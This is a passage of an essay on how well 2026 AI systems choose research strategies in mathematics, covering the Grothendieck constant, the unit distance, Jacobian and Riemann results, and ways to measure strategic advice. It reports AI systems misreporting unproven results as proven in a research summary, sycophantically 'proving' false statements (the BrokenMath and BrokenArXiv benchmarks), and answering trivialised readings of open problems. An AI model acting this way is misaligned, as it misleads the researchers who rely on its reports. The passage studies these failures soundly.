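The number the system recorded, 1.7802243, is a true upper bound on K_G, but the system had no proof of it at the time. The October result of Heilman and colleagues puts K_G below 1.779893, and *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality* (Peng, 2026) lowers this slightly to 1.77987164. The best upper bound that passed the system's checks during the run was about 1.78133.

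The failure still matters, because the AI uses the summary to decide what to do in later sessions. If the summary lists a guess as a proven result, the AI may build on it or stop looking for a proof.

### Execution, judgement and research state

Li and colleagues rate the system's technical execution as strong, its research judgement as limited and its handling of the research state as fragile.

Execution here means more than routine calculation. The system found the central idea of the proof, the straight-line constraint, without any mathematical hint from the operators, who had asked only for a general theorem and more theory. Finding that idea counts as strategy in the sense used in the first section. The operators contributed mainly by deciding which problem the system should work on.

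The failures of judgement share a pattern. The system chose another variation over an explanation of why the variations had failed, numerical evidence over a theorem, and a sharp result about a special case over a weaker result covering every case. It was poor at recognising when to change course, as were Schoenfeld's students.

It is harder to tell whether the models or the harness caused the memory failures. The harness kept an archive too large for a model to read at once, along with a short summary that the system rewrote about two hundred times. The operators also kept changing the rules for what to store. A better design might have attached each caveat to its number so that no rewrite could separate them. The lost warning is therefore evidence about this harness as well as the models.

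Li and colleagues suggest that the overall pattern arises because language models are trained far more on execution than on judgement. Papers and textbooks contain finished proofs but leave out most of the abandoned attempts and changes of plan. Developers can also automatically reward a model for a correct answer or a valid proof, but the benefit of changing direction may take weeks to appear and is hard to score. This would also explain the lost caveat. If each rewrite of the summary imitates a finished paper, it will keep the headline numbers and tend to drop doubts about them.

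This explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it. They proposed it after seeing the failures, so its fit with session 44 is not independent support. Researchers could test it by training one of two similar models on records of research in progress and comparing how the two manage a project. There is also a simpler explanation for part of the record. The run began with a search for better upper bounds, and a system trained to follow instructions may keep searching until someone changes its instructions.

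Other work on the same constant offers thin evidence for the same conclusion. Steven Heilman used ChatGPT 5.2 for some supporting lemmas in *A Lower Bound for Grothendieck's Constant* (March 2026). He wrote that it contributed nothing to the strategy and that many of its strategic suggestions were "of negative value". In their October paper, he and his coauthors credit GPT-6 Astra with help in the numerical search, the certification and some of the proofs. They don't complain about its strategic suggestions, but they also don't say that it proposed the method.

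A test from November suggests that AI is still poor at judging which problems it can solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 100 conjectures, which did not include the most famous ones, on a scale that started at 50 percent. Copies of the model then worked on the conjectures with computer tools and access to the literature, and resolved 9 of the 87 that counted. Even estimates of 50 percent for all 87 would have implied about 43 successes. The scale's high minimum may explain some of the overconfidence.

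Low success rates are normal on such problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of 68 conjectures and four other models resolved none. But a mathematician choosing projects needs to know which attempts are unlikely to succeed, and the November model's forecasts would have been a bad guide to that.

### Proving false statements

When a user asks for a proof of something false, the right next step is to say so or to look for a counterexample. Models often write a proof anyway. AI researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user. Tao may have encountered this when ChatGPT failed to challenge his assumption about spheres.

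*BrokenMath* (2025) was the first benchmark of this behaviour in written proofs. It uses problems from 2025 competitions that a language model altered into false statements and experts then refined. The best model tested, GPT-5, gave sycophantic answers 29 percent of the time.

A newer benchmark, BrokenArXiv, does the same with research mathematics. The team behind MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, describes it in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). They take a statement from the abstract of a recent paper and make it false, for example by reversing an implication or by restating a conjecture that the paper disproves. Then they ask a model to prove it. The model passes if it identifies the statement as false or admits that it has no proof, and fails if it claims to have one. The May results cover 87 statements:

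| Model | False statements handled correctly | Score on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 14.2% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 13.7% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 47.0% |

GPT-5.4 was nearly as good as GPT-5.5 at olympiad proofs, but it claimed to prove more than twice as many false statements. A model can evidently be good at writing proofs and still fail to notice when no proof exists. The models had no tools in this test, so they couldn't use a program to search for a counterexample, as they could in a research harness.

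Another weakness is that every statement in the benchmark is false, so a model that rejected everything would get full marks. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, trained a small model on pairs of true and corrupted statements from research papers. Its score rose from 40 to 87 percent on a version of the BrokenArXiv test that asks the model to disprove the statement. But on a balanced set of 200 true and 200 false statements, it got 64 percent right and rejected 51.5 percent of the true ones. Most of the gain on BrokenArXiv could have come from saying "false" more often.

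GPT-5.5 probably didn't score 71.7 percent just by refusing, since it also had the best score on MathArena's ordinary research questions. A balanced test would still be much more convincing.

All of the models in the table are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unclear how often the newest models claim to prove false statements. They do look for counterexamples when the question invites them. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) gave models including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra Pro a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent papers and asked for proofs or counterexamples. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55, and 84 percent of these answers survived a review by a language model. But that prompt left the answer open, whereas a mathematician who is already convinced that a lemma is true will probably ask for a proof, which is the case BrokenArXiv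 tests. Until there are better figures for the newest models, it would be sensible to ask them whether a statement is true before asking for a proof.

### Answering an easier question

A model can also give a correct answer to the wrong question. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found many examples, which they report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini, on 700 problems that the online Erdős database listed as open. After automatic filtering, human experts graded 200 candidate solutions:

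- 137 were fundamentally flawed
- 50 were technically correct but did not answer the question Erdős had in mind
- 13 were correct answers to the intended question

About four in five of the technically correct solutions did not solve the intended problem. They often relied on a reading that made the problem trivial, as allowing zeros would do to Fermat's Last Theorem.

Even Lean will accept a proof based on a misreading of the problem if the formal statement contains the same misreading. To catch the error, a reader has to know why someone asked the question, and should be suspicious of a trivial answer to a problem that has been open for decades.

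Sometimes the problem statement is at fault rather than the model. Erdős often stated problems briefly, and a specialist would supply conditions that he left out. In the November study of 100 conjectures, the researchers omitted a technical condition from one problem, and three other entries turned out not to be clear true-or-false questions. In that study, each attempt had to begin by reconstructing the exact statement from its source, and a second copy of the model then checked the hypotheses and scope of any claimed solution. These precautions take little effort, though the second copy could misread the problem in the same way as the first.

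It is uncertain whether newer models misread problems less often. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* compares its models' counterexamples with what the conjectures' authors intended, separately from checking correctness. The distinction therefore still matters for GPT-6 Astra Pro, but this comparison doesn't establish a misreading rate to compare with DeepMind's. The two samples also differ, because a conjecture in a recent paper usually comes with definitions and context that an entry in a problem database lacks.

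### Missing routes in the Poincaré formalization

The best evidence about recent models comes from the formalization of the Poincaré conjecture by Zhang and colleagues, who relied mainly on GPT-6 Astra and used Claude Fable 5.1 for checking and diagnosis. The conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003, is that any finite three-dimensional space without boundary in which every loop can shrink to a point is topologically a sphere. A published book lays out the proof in detail, so the AI agents didn't need to discover a strategy, but they had to work out how to fill in whatever the book left out.

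One example concerns Ricci flow, a process that smooths a curved space over time and sometimes produces points where the curvature grows without bound. To study such a point, mathematicians zoom in on it and take a limit. The agents had a theorem that provides limits for complete spaces, which have no missing edges, but this step needed a limit for only a small region. Mathematicians saw that the theorem didn't cover this case, although it had seemed that the agents were just failing to apply it. The mathematicians identified the missing local argument and explained how to finish the proof, and the agents could then work on these pieces as separate tasks.

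In another example, a statement about deforming loops left out an assumption. The argument needed a ring-shaped surface joining two loops, but such a surface may not exist even if both loops wind around a circle the same number of times. More proof attempts wouldn't have helped, because the statement had to change. GPT-6 Astra had written the formal statements and both models had reviewed them, but mathematicians had designed the milestones, so the omission may not have been the AI's alone.

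Zhang and colleagues report that agents repeatedly had trouble judging whether a stronger claim followed from the source, whether two descriptions referred to the same geometric object, and whether an intermediate result would help prove the final theorem. The last problem resembles what went wrong in sessions 32 to 51 of the Grothendieck run. In a false start over the summer, the project's agents produced about 500,000 lines of Lean code from textbooks, working on broad tasks such as "formalize this chapter". Much of the code was verified, but the team found it hard to tell how much closer they were to the theorem.

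In September they started again with 90 milestones, each with a precise Lean statement that mathematicians reviewed before or during the work. The main phase then took slightly more than two weeks and cost about $25,000. The milestones served the same purpose as the operators' directives in the Grothendieck run, except that people made most of the decisions in advance. The models also changed between the two attempts, so the new plan may not be the only reason for the speed.

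The study describes a few blocked tasks but doesn't count how often agents got stuck or recovered without help, so it can't provide a failure rate. It also contains some evidence in the agents' favour, since their finished Lean proofs do not always follow the book. The team plans to examine these departures for new arguments, especially around the tasks where the agents first got stuck.

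## Do AI solutions of open problems show that it can choose a strategy?

Since January 2026, AI systems have helped settle some of the best-known problems in mathematics, and people did not always supply the plan. The Grothendieck run, however, fits a common view that humans direct and AI executes, because people decided what to work on and the AI did most of the mathematics. So does Tao's remark, made that January, that the more AI had contributed to solving an open problem, the simpler the solution tended to be.

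"Directing" covers four decisions:

- which problem to attack
- whether to prove the statement or disprove it
- which approach to take
- when to abandon an approach

Choosing the problem is research judgement more than strategy, but people usually have it in mind when they say that humans direct the research. We can ask who made each decision behind each of the famous results of 2026.

### Unit distances

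In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that some diagonal steps also have length 1. If the spacing is 1/5, a step of three squares across and four up has length 1, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge then has 12 neighbours at distance 1 instead of 4, and with a spacing of 1/65 it has 36.

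A finer grid also needs many more points, so this trick produces only slightly more than n pairs. It produces about n to the power 1 + C/log log n, where C is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found arrangements that do this. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that the exponent can be 1.014.

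The idea starts from Erdős's grid. We can write its points as complex numbers a + bi. In this number system, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives the diagonal step above, (3 + 4i)/5. Erdős got more steps by using more primes, which required finer grids. The model instead kept a fixed set of primes and moved to larger and larger number systems, where each of those primes splits into more and more factors.

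If f measures the size of the number system, the number of steps of length 1 grows like a^f and the number of points grows like b^f, where a and b are constants. The number of neighbours per point therefore grows like a fixed power of the number of points, which Erdős thought could not happen. The larger systems have higher dimensions, but the model chose a type in which a step of length 1 still has length 1 after projection onto the plane.

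Another difficulty is that the points of number systems usually become more thinly spread as the systems grow, which would cancel the gain. The model avoided this by using a class field tower, an infinite sequence of number systems in which the points don't thin out. Number theorists have known how to build such towers since the 1960s.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof that needs only one prime, such as 101. Its explicit example gives an exponent about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

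### Who chose the route?

OpenAI chose the problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems for testing a general-purpose model. The company says it didn't aim the model at this problem in particular or build software to search through proof strategies. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition.

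The model also settled on a disproof, although most experts probably believed the conjecture. In the sphere problem, by contrast, ChatGPT kept helping Tao with a false inequality. OpenAI's announcement doesn't quote the prompt, so we don't know how strongly it suggested looking for a counterexample.

The model's written reasoning is direct evidence about the approach. It includes the observation that the best arrangements can in principle use algebraic numbers, but that these may have enormous degree, meaning that they belong to very large number systems. This is followed by the suggestion that the degree may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples", and then by a turn to number fields. A mathematician who wrote this would get credit for a strategic idea.

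It is harder to say how new the idea was. Alon and colleagues trace the main ingredients to earlier work, and mathematicians had already used class field towers to pack spheres and design codes. They identify the key novelty as two lemmas and the decision to let the size of the number system grow without limit. They also found the AI's argument needlessly complicated in places. It used many primes where one is enough, and a type of tower that is slightly awkward to use.

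Arul Shankar, one of the mathematicians who checked the proof, wrote that it shows AI models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas, and then carrying them out to fruition". But Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*).

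These views are compatible. Most good research papers combine known tools in a way nobody has tried, and very few invent a new tool. Choosing this approach counts as strategy by the ordinary standard for human mathematicians.

A less famous result supports the same conclusion. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem and got a solution. When an expert works with a model, the expert may supply the plan without noticing. That is much less likely when the model is given only the problem statement.

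### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerns maps that send each point of a space to another point by polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is one-to-one on a small enough region around any point. The conjecture is that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, a polynomial formula reverses the map everywhere, so no two points land in the same place.

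On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a three-dimensional counterexample he had found with Claude Fable 5. Its Jacobian is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone comfortable with algebra can check this in a few minutes. The two-dimensional case is still open.

The formula does not show why it works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Tao calculates that 1,299 coefficients have to cancel, so a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find the example. He then presents a geometric explanation that other mathematicians had started to work out.

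The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) splits into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, because any of the three roots can go into the linear factor. So the map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one sends three different pairs to this cubic, if we treat pairs that differ only by a constant moved between the factors as the same.

If the cubic changes very slightly, its roots move only slightly, so we can still tell which one came from the linear factor. The map is therefore one-to-one near each pair of factors that don't share a root. But it is three-to-one overall, and the conjecture rules out that combination.

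The remaining step is to get the right space. A linear and a quadratic polynomial together have five coefficients. One condition ensures that the two polynomials share no root and prevents moving a constant factor from one to the other. A second condition fixes one coefficient of their product, which leaves three dimensions. With the right second condition, a polynomial change of coordinates turns the remaining set into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this by calculation but says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

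This is a beautiful idea, but we can't credit it to Claude, because the explanation came afterwards. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) wrote in September that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the example, beyond his use of AI. Van den Essen has worked on the conjecture since 1985, and he shows how someone could have reached a counterexample with elementary mathematics. The model may have thought of multiplying polynomials, but it may also have run a clever computer search or followed detailed suggestions from Alpöge.

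Alpöge credits Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago with suggesting the problem, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Mathew was pleased that people could check the answer but wanted "to be able to tell a story" about it.

Mathematicians understood much of this within days, partly with the help of AI. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) credits an early geometric explanation to a comment Andy Jiang posted the day after Alpöge's announcement, and notes that Jiang had also used AI.

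### The Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic's first reported attempt on the Riemann hypothesis failed. In August, the company said it had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attack the problem. The model instead made significant progress on a related question about the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. Anthropic calls the result an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Claude volunteered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

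Recognising that a failed attempt has produced something worth publishing takes a little research judgement. The Grothendieck system was poor at such decisions, so the episode is encouraging, but it is only one case, and Anthropic chose to publicise it.

In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis and that human experts had worked through the proof. In November, Alpöge and Claude produced a Lean proof of the full hypothesis, which the Lean community then verified.

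The proof is derived from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for an analogous problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it has at least a double zero at every solution, there can be at most six solutions. A higher multiplicity gives a tighter bound.

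Multiplicity is hard to carry over to whole numbers because we test whether a polynomial has a repeated zero by differentiating it, and nobody knows a useful way to differentiate a whole number. The new proof instead uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift substitutes for extra multiplicity. To study the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, so the chain grows without limit as X does. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

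By his own account, Alpöge chose the problem, which he had hoped to work on since he was a student. He and Claude had found two useful ideas in a simpler setting, and he steered the work towards a similar setting for the primes. Claude then moved ahead of him, partly because the proof needed a branch of the theory of automorphic forms that he had not mastered. Claude made some of the most important choices about how to follow the general direction he had set.

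That is one participant's recollection of several hectic weeks, and Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude. Outsiders are also unsure how to judge his part. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage wonders whether Alpöge's success comes from skill with AI or from better models and more computing, and guesses "some of both". Persiflage first compares him to someone who found a book in an infinite library and took it off the shelf, but withdraws the wording in a later footnote because it suggests that he did very little, and adds, "I don't know how to judge Levent's achievement".

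### When people had the plan

Alpöge has also worked on a project in which the plan clearly came from people. The problem was whether the equations for a moving fluid can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow develops infinite values in a finite time. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to produce a blow-up by applying a rough force to the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge then used several language models to extend the method to smooth forces. This difference is important because, as Quanta Magazine explains, the million-dollar Navier–Stokes problem requires a smooth force.

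Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas behind the work. The AI's task was to take an existing programme further than its inventors had. This probably involved many smaller strategic choices, but the main approach already existed.

The sequel to the Jacobian counterexample, Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026), is similar. It constructs counterexamples in every dimension above two. Gao states that the main idea and framework are his own and that Claude Fable 5 assisted with the proofs and the writing.

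| Result | Problem | Prove or disprove | Main approach | When to abandon an approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | OpenAI, as part of a collection | Model | Model | Unclear, since the published reasoning is abridged |
| Jacobian conjecture | Mathew suggested it to Alpöge | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge, who wanted a proof | Alpöge and Claude | Unclear |
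| Fluids with a smooth force | People | People | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Unclear |
| Higher-dimensional Jacobian examples | Gao | Already settled | Gao | Unclear |

The table doesn't support a general rule that humans direct and AI executes. In the unit distance case, the model made at least two of the four decisions, and in the Riemann case it shared the most important one. But people chose the problem every time, and the last column is almost empty. The Grothendieck system had the most trouble deciding when to stop, and the famous successes give very little evidence about whether newer models are better at it.

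### Choosing or searching

One possible objection is that AI tries everything rather than choosing a good strategy. Jacob Tsimerman, who worked with Alon on the unit distance remarks, told Scientific American that besides trying all known methods, AI systems can pursue long and difficult lines of attack that would overwhelm a human mathematician. Klainerman reports that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September took up to 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing.

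With that many agents, none of them needs to be good at knowing when to abandon an approach. If 9,999 spend a week on hopeless approaches and one succeeds, the problem is solved. But a mathematician with a single chat window could lose a month of work to a hopeless approach. So a company's success on a famous problem is weak evidence that the same model would give good advice about what to try next.

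Despite this objection, finding the strategy was still an achievement. There are far too many ways to combine known methods for any system to try them all, so even 10,000 agents must begin with plausible ideas. In the unit distance case, the hard part was seeing that a question about points in the plane might depend on very large number systems. Many strong mathematicians had thought about the problem over 80 years without making that idea work. The belief that Erdős was right probably held some of them back, and a model that spends a long time on the unpopular answer has an advantage there.

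Tao's remark from January no longer describes the leading results. The unit distance proof uses fairly advanced number theory, and the Riemann proof is extremely long. The Jacobian counterexample is simple to state and check, but Tao thinks it would have been very hard to find by brute force. His remark may still hold for routine problems. The Decoder reports that he has more recently warned that mathematicians could face "proof overload", with results arriving faster than people can review them. He expects the community to keep deciding which results matter and what research should aim for.

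Another reason to doubt AI's strategic ability was that it might be solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, argues that this was a reasonable suspicion until November. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the test case for decades beforehand, so nobody can say of this result that Anthropic searched through a list of famous problems and announced whichever one it solved. This is a good argument for the model's ability, but it is weaker evidence about who chose the strategy, since a mathematician who had prepared for the problem for years was working alongside the model.

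### What a solved problem teaches

Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton who studies black holes and fluids, accepts many of the AI results but thinks people overrate them. He argues that mathematics also has to find out which truths matter and how they connect, and that proving theorems is not its main purpose. A proof may settle a famous question without explaining anything.

His main example is the Navier–Stokes solution. Klainerman says the flows it constructs are exceedingly complicated, unphysical, and probably unstable under small disturbances, though nobody has shown the instability yet. He therefore thinks they teach us little about real fluids. He would rather know whether fluids stay smooth for all time from all but an exceptional set of starting conditions. He says that before computers could help, he would have considered it "professional malpractice" to encourage someone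 to construct such a solution.

He also compares Niels Henrik Abel with Évariste Galois. Abel proved that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of degree five. Galois then used the symmetries of an equation's solutions to explain which equations have such a formula. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's theory transformed algebra.

The comparison is fair, but it also weakens Klainerman's argument. Galois developed his theory after Abel had settled the basic question, so an answer that explains little can come before a good theory. Something similar happened with the Jacobian conjecture in July. The formula alone explained nothing, but within two weeks of seeing it, mathematicians had an infinite family of examples, a method for higher dimensions and a geometric picture that people had failed to find in 87 years of work on the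 conjecture.

People learn more from the solutions to some problems than to others. Thomas Bloom asked whether mathematicians understand discrete geometry better after the unit distance proof, and OpenAI quotes his answer as "a moderated yes". He thinks the proof shows that number theory has much more to offer the subject than people suspected. Erdős's conjecture was false, but several experts told Scientific American that a proof of it would have been much richer than a counterexample, because it would probably have needed new insights that apply elsewhere. On the Riemann hypothesis, Persiflage ends by saying that "the work on RH can begin" now that there is a proof to study.

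Klainerman also concedes that AI can suggest promising approaches and change course when an attempt fails. So he doesn't dispute that it can find a way to reach a stated goal, but he doubts whether it can invent the concepts and questions that make a goal worth stating.

### Choosing problems and building theories

There is much less evidence of AI success on those larger decisions. Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg in July that people had tried to get machines to ask mathematical questions, with abysmal results. The questions were "either boring or obviously true or obviously false". He pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis is named after the person who posed it, and that posing the right question takes a brilliant mathematician.

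Some people at the AI companies say much the same. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who wrote after one of the company's announcements that its Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". He had a strong incentive to claim more, which makes his caution somewhat more credible.

Tsimerman expects this to change. In a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, he predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Klainerman calls such predictions irresponsible, partly because they demoralise young mathematicians. That is a good reason to be careful about making them, but it has no bearing on whether Tsimerman is right. Confident statements about what AI can't do have turned out to be wrong this year. Few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved in 2026,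 and Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters were still predicting 2035 a week before the announcement.

The evidence is also thin because these projects rarely let a model choose its own problem. When a company gives its system a famous problem, the result doesn't show whether the system would have picked a good one. Claude's by-product in August is one of the few cases in which a model produced a worthwhile result that nobody had asked for, and even then Anthropic had told it where to start.

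### Attempts that nobody has seen

It is hard to judge from successes alone how well an AI chooses strategies. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI's announcement does not say how many Erdős problems were in the collection or how many the model failed to solve, and the company published only an abridged version of the model's reasoning. The announcement also includes a later test of how often OpenAI's models solve this problem with different amounts of computing. The test helps show whether the first success was a fluke, but it covers a problem the company already knew its model could solve.

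We know of at least one earlier failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis because Anthropic reported it. Alpöge has described the main stages of the successful work, but a short timeline can't show which of Claude's suggestions he rejected, or which of his own ideas Claude should have talked him out of.

Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves programs by trial and error, on 67 mathematical problems and published all the results. The system slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short of it for the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The researchers also noticed that it worked better when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this", though they don't know why.

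## How can strategic advice be measured?

AlphaEvolve's results were easy to score because each of its 67 problems had a best known result to compare with. Advice like "start with surfaces that are almost round" has no such benchmark. A mathematician who follows it may not know for months whether it was good, and may never know whether other advice would have been better.

### Why a plan is harder to score than a step

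A referee can check a step as soon as someone writes it down. The result of a plan comes much later and also depends on many other decisions. The mathematician has usually followed only one plan, so there is no second result to compare with the first.

Even when the outcome of an attempt is known, it doesn't reliably show how good the plan was. ChatGPT's plan for the random string problem was close to one that worked, but the proof failed because of a misquoted theorem. A poor plan can also succeed if a strong mathematician repairs it along the way. Referees who grade whole solutions, as First Proof's do, see only the combined effect of planning and execution.

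Some AI systems try to distinguish flawed strategy from flawed execution. *QED* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes a plan, another writes the proof, and a "regulator" decides whether a failure lies in the execution, the plan or the overall strategy. The regulator might allow three attempts at a proof before it asks for a revised plan, which is sensible because one failed attempt is weak evidence against the plan. But its diagnosis is also an AI judgement, so researchers would have to compare it with mathematicians' conclusions about the same failures before using it as a measurement.

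### Rating plans before anyone carries them out

The easiest method is to ask experts to rate a plan before anyone tries it, without telling them who wrote it. Hiding the author prevents bias for or against AI, and asking early keeps the outcome from influencing the rating.

The best test of such ratings comes from research on language processing. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, started with research ideas that experts had already rated without knowing whether a researcher or an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written them. Forty-three researchers then each carried out one randomly assigned idea, spending about 100 hours on average. A panel of 58 reviewers judged the finished projects, also blind.

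| Mean score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The experts had preferred the AI's ideas on every measure, but that advantage disappeared once people had carried the ideas out. The small final lead for human ideas could be due to chance, though the larger fall in the AI's scores is much harder to explain by chance. An idea's early rating was mostly a weak predictor of its later one, and the AI ideas initially rated most exciting tended to end up with lower excitement scores.

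Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a very old model, and newer models may have ideas that hold up better. But the result is also a reason for caution about expert ratings, because the raters were specialists in the field and still could not tell which ideas would work.

No comparable study of mathematicians rating proof plans has been found, but AI systems do rate plans for their own use. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a harness in which one agent writes a short "strategy card" that must name the first hard obstruction, and another agent attacks the card. A "readiness gate" then approves the strategy, sends it back for more work, or lets it proceed with a list of things still to prove.

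*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) has a model score the outline of a Lean proof. The model can veto a fundamentally flawed plan, and it gives a low mark to one that would work but doesn't make the problem much simpler. The model also sees a human-written description of a proof, so its job is much easier than judging a plan for an open problem. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) has AI referees judge whether a strong researcher should spend substantial time on a conjecture at all. It instructs them to look for reasons to say no, such as a counterexample or a short proof.

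These ratings help decide what the systems work on. To find out how good the ratings are, someone would also have to follow up the plans the raters reject, because otherwise nobody would notice if they had rejected a good one.

Ratings also reflect what the raters already believe. Experts who believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture would probably have given a low rating to a plan to disprove it using enormous number systems. A writer who wants a high rating can also describe the easy parts confidently and leave the hard part vague. Requiring every plan to name its main obstacle makes this harder, though a writer can still name a lesser one.

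### Giving the same solver different plans

A more direct test is to give one solver a set of problems with and without a plan. The difference in success rates is the value of the plan to that solver. Suppose an AI model attempts 40 problems on its own, and fresh copies of it then attempt the same problems with plans from an AI adviser or from an expert. The numbers here are invented:

| Plan | Problems solved | Success rate | Value of the plan |
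|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 40 | 25% | – |
| AI's plan | 12 of 40 | 30% | 5 percentage points |
| Expert's plan | 22 of 40 | 55% | 30 percentage points |

The AI's plans gave this solver two extra successes, a sixth of the benefit from the expert's plans, and a gain that small could easily be luck. The AI's plans may also have done harm that the average doesn't show. For example, they might have led to seven new solutions but prevented five that the solver would have found by itself.

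Using the same solver each time removes most of the effect of execution skill from the comparison. But another solver might benefit very differently from the same plans. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a strategy's usefulness as the probability that a particular model solves a particular problem when its prompt includes the strategy.

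One study used 4,895 hard competition problems, each with one solution by a person and one by a model. Researchers extracted strategies from these solutions, such as looking for similar triangles or setting up coordinates, and gave them one at a time to two small models. The strategies that appeared most often in successful solutions did not necessarily help. Advice to use coordinates or split into cases often worked better when it came from a model's solution, while advice about similar triangles or prime factors worked better when it came from a person's. In one example, the solver succeeded only with a combination of the human strategy and the model's.

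Liang and colleagues also point out that correct and relevant guidance sometimes makes a model do worse. A plan that would help a colleague may therefore hurt a small model that can't fill in the gaps, and a very strong model might not need the plan.

Only partial versions of this test exist near research level. In the statistics study described in the first section, models solved three problems after a hint or clarification, but these were only a few chosen cases. *MathCoPilot* reports that models produced valid Lean proofs roughly twice as often when they first wrote a proof in ordinary language. However, the models made their own plans, and the 21 problems were mostly undergraduate mathematics or easier.

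*MathAdv* (2026) also studies how hints in ordinary language affect Lean proofs. Its analysis of failures shows how a reasonable plan can look worthless. A model may choose a valid Lean command that can't prove the current claim, or rely on a library theorem that doesn't exist. If this happens on most attempts, even a good plan will barely raise the success rate.

First Proof would suit a proper trial, since its organisers already have the June contributors' main ideas. They could give a model the right idea on some runs and an AI-written plan on others. The trial would need problems that the model sometimes solves. If the model fails every time under all three conditions, as it might on a famous open problem, the comparison is uninformative.

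The easiest way to cheat is to put part of the solution in the plan, such as a proof of the key lemma, which is the hard part. A length limit helps somewhat, but a single formula can be most of a proof, as Minkowski's formula was for star-shaped surfaces. The method also gives no credit for a failed attempt that shows where the difficulty lies, which was the main thing Tao learned from his attempt on the sphere problem.

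### Forecasting which approaches will work

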